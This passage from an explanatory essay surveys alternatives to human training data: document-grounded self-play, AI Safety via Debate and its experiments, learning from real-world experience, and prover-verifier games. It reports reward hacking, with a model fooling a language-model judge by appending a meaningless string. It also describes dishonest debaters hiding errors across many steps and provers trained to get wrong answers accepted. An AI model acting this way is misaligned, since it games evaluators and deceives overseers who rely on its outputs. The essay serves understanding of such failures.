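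Giving the proposer documents addresses a weakness of the closed loops, because a document can contain a fact that neither role knew. The proposer also keeps its advantage over the solver, since it can always open another document. But the solver is told only whether its answer matched, so it may never learn the year of a treaty if all its guesses are wrong.

SPICE turns documents into questions with reference answers. This works much better for asking when a treaty was signed than for asking why. The reference answer to why it was signed is one historian's opinion, and a solver that learns to match that opinion is again imitating human data.

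### Debate as a game in language

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a different substitute in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model take opposite sides of a question and argue in turn, and a human judge decides which copy wins. As in self-play at Go, the game is zero-sum and the opponents are equally strong.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point, and might not have thought of passports without the debate.

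A short debate can represent a very large argument. If each statement allows five possible objections and the debate lasts ten turns, it could go almost 10 million ways, but the judge reads only one. The objections nobody raised still matter, like the unplayed moves in a game record, because a debater who had a winning objection would have used it. Irving and colleagues express this in complexity theory terms. A judge who can quickly check a finished argument can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes working out who wins many board games.

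The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misjudges the final point. Irving and colleagues hope that in practice lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that's wrong, training rewards whatever persuades the judge. The rules of debate give each debater an opponent with opposing interests, but the score still comes from the judge. The debaters at least have a reason to stay intelligible, unlike the negotiating programs that drifted away from English.

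The paper's own experiment used handwritten digits. A classifier that saw only six pixels of a digit was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, one honestly and the other in support of a wrong answer, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. Later experiments used text, mostly questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not:

- Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people short written arguments for two answers, and these didn't help them answer correctly.
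- Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate at greater length. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.
- Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without any help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, compared with 48. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements.
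- Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate usually beat a single adviser. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results elsewhere were mixed.

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained theirs by self-play, rewarding each debater for convincing a model judge. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. When they trained a single adviser to persuade the judge, accuracy didn't improve. Having an opponent evidently mattered, though the gain was small compared with what self-play achieved in Go.

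In the story experiments, the debaters could usually support their claims with quotations that software checked against the text, so part of the task had a mechanical checker. Researchers could measure the judges' accuracy only because the questions also had known answers. Advice on changing careers has neither a mechanical checker nor known answers, so a debate about it could keep producing confident verdicts even if the judge was often wrong.

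Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe how a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that the honest debater knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. The dishonest debater may then not need to fool the judge on any single point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the rules of debate to prevent this, and proved that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of individual steps, which may not be true of a long historical argument.

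### Silver and Sutton on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that the missing score should come from an answer's real-world consequences. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where a person scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge its recipe better than a cook who has only read it. Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from such consequences over months or years, using exam results for a tutor, for example, or heart rate and sleep for a health adviser. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they expect experience to become a far larger source of improvement than human data.

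The proposal would supply facts that closed self-play can't, and it would replace the judge with something closer to the goal. But it gives up the speed and repeatability of a simulator. An agent that advises people on careers has to wait years for each result and never sees how the other choice would have turned out. The proposal offers even less for history, though an agent could test an explanation against documents it hadn't yet read.

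Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further in rejecting human data. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that starts without pretraining and discovers all knowledge through its own experience. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. The new cofounders include Wojciech Czarnecki, lead author of the paper on spinning tops.

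FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, says the company has not released a paper, a benchmark result or a demonstration. Based on interviews with the founders, the site describes a plan for large simulated worlds in which many agents interact and might develop trade, communication and tool use. It reports that Silver expects "extremely strong evidence" for the approach by about October 2027. FutureSearch's own median forecast for a first public result is February 2028.

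Simulated worlds would again provide experience that is easy to generate and repeat, but agents that invented a language there would have no reason to invent English. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, with whom he founded Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. Sutton shares Silver's preference for experience over human data, but apparently disagrees with Silver's company about getting that experience from simulators.

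Silver's view would gain strong support if a system that had never trained on human text learned a useful real task with much less human data than a pretrained model needs. Success in the company's own simulations would show only that the method extends beyond board games. If the system became useful only after ordinary pretraining, that would count against the plan.

### Sutskever on competition

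Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was once among the strongest supporters of self-play. In an email from OpenAI's early years, he wrote that it produces "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have a very complex best strategy. He also valued that opponents of similar intelligence always give each other a suitable challenge.

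He was more reserved when Patel interviewed him in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. He said self-play was attractive because it could create models with computing power and no data. But he now considered its older form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow", because it develops little beyond skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought self-play had found a use in related methods, such as debate, prover-verifier training and judges rewarded for finding mistakes.

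In prover-verifier training, one model writes solutions and another learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. OpenAI researchers tested a version in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). One prover tried to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and another tried to get it to accept incorrect ones. The verifier became harder to fool, and people could check the first prover's solutions more easily. But the researchers trained the verifier on school maths problems with known answers, so this form of self-play also relied on a mechanical checker.

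Sutskever's criticism that self-play is narrow would look wrong if practice at competitive games made models much better at unrelated work, such as explaining history, and helped more than the same amount of ordinary training. SPIRAL's gains in maths from training on poker are limited evidence of such transfer. To support his more hopeful claim about debate, researchers would need to show that judges keep getting more accurate as debaters become much more capable than the judges. They would need to test this on questions whose answers they know but the judge cannot look up.

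### Karpathy on the missing reward

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in an August 2024 post that nobody has a criterion for summarising an article or telling a joke that is as objective as winning is in Go. He imagined training AlphaGo without that criterion, the way developers train chatbots on human preferences. People would look at pairs of Go positions and say which they liked better, a network would learn to predict their choices, and the program would train to get high ratings from that network. He expected this to fail because people's feelings about a position can be misleading and because the program would soon find strange positions that the network happened to rate highly.

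He gave an example of the second problem when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. A model in training suddenly began to get perfect marks from a language-model judge. Its solutions ended in a meaningless string of letters, which for some reason led the judge to mark them fully correct. Developers can add such a string to the judge's training, but the next version of the judge will have other weaknesses. KataGo's developers had much the same experience with the ring attack.

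Karpathy doesn't consider the problem unsolvable in principle. To show that they had solved it, researchers would have to train a model with a learned judge for far longer than J-Zero's ten rounds, and people who had no part in the training would have to keep preferring the newer versions' answers without knowing which version wrote them. For advice, researchers would also have to find out how things went for the people who followed it.
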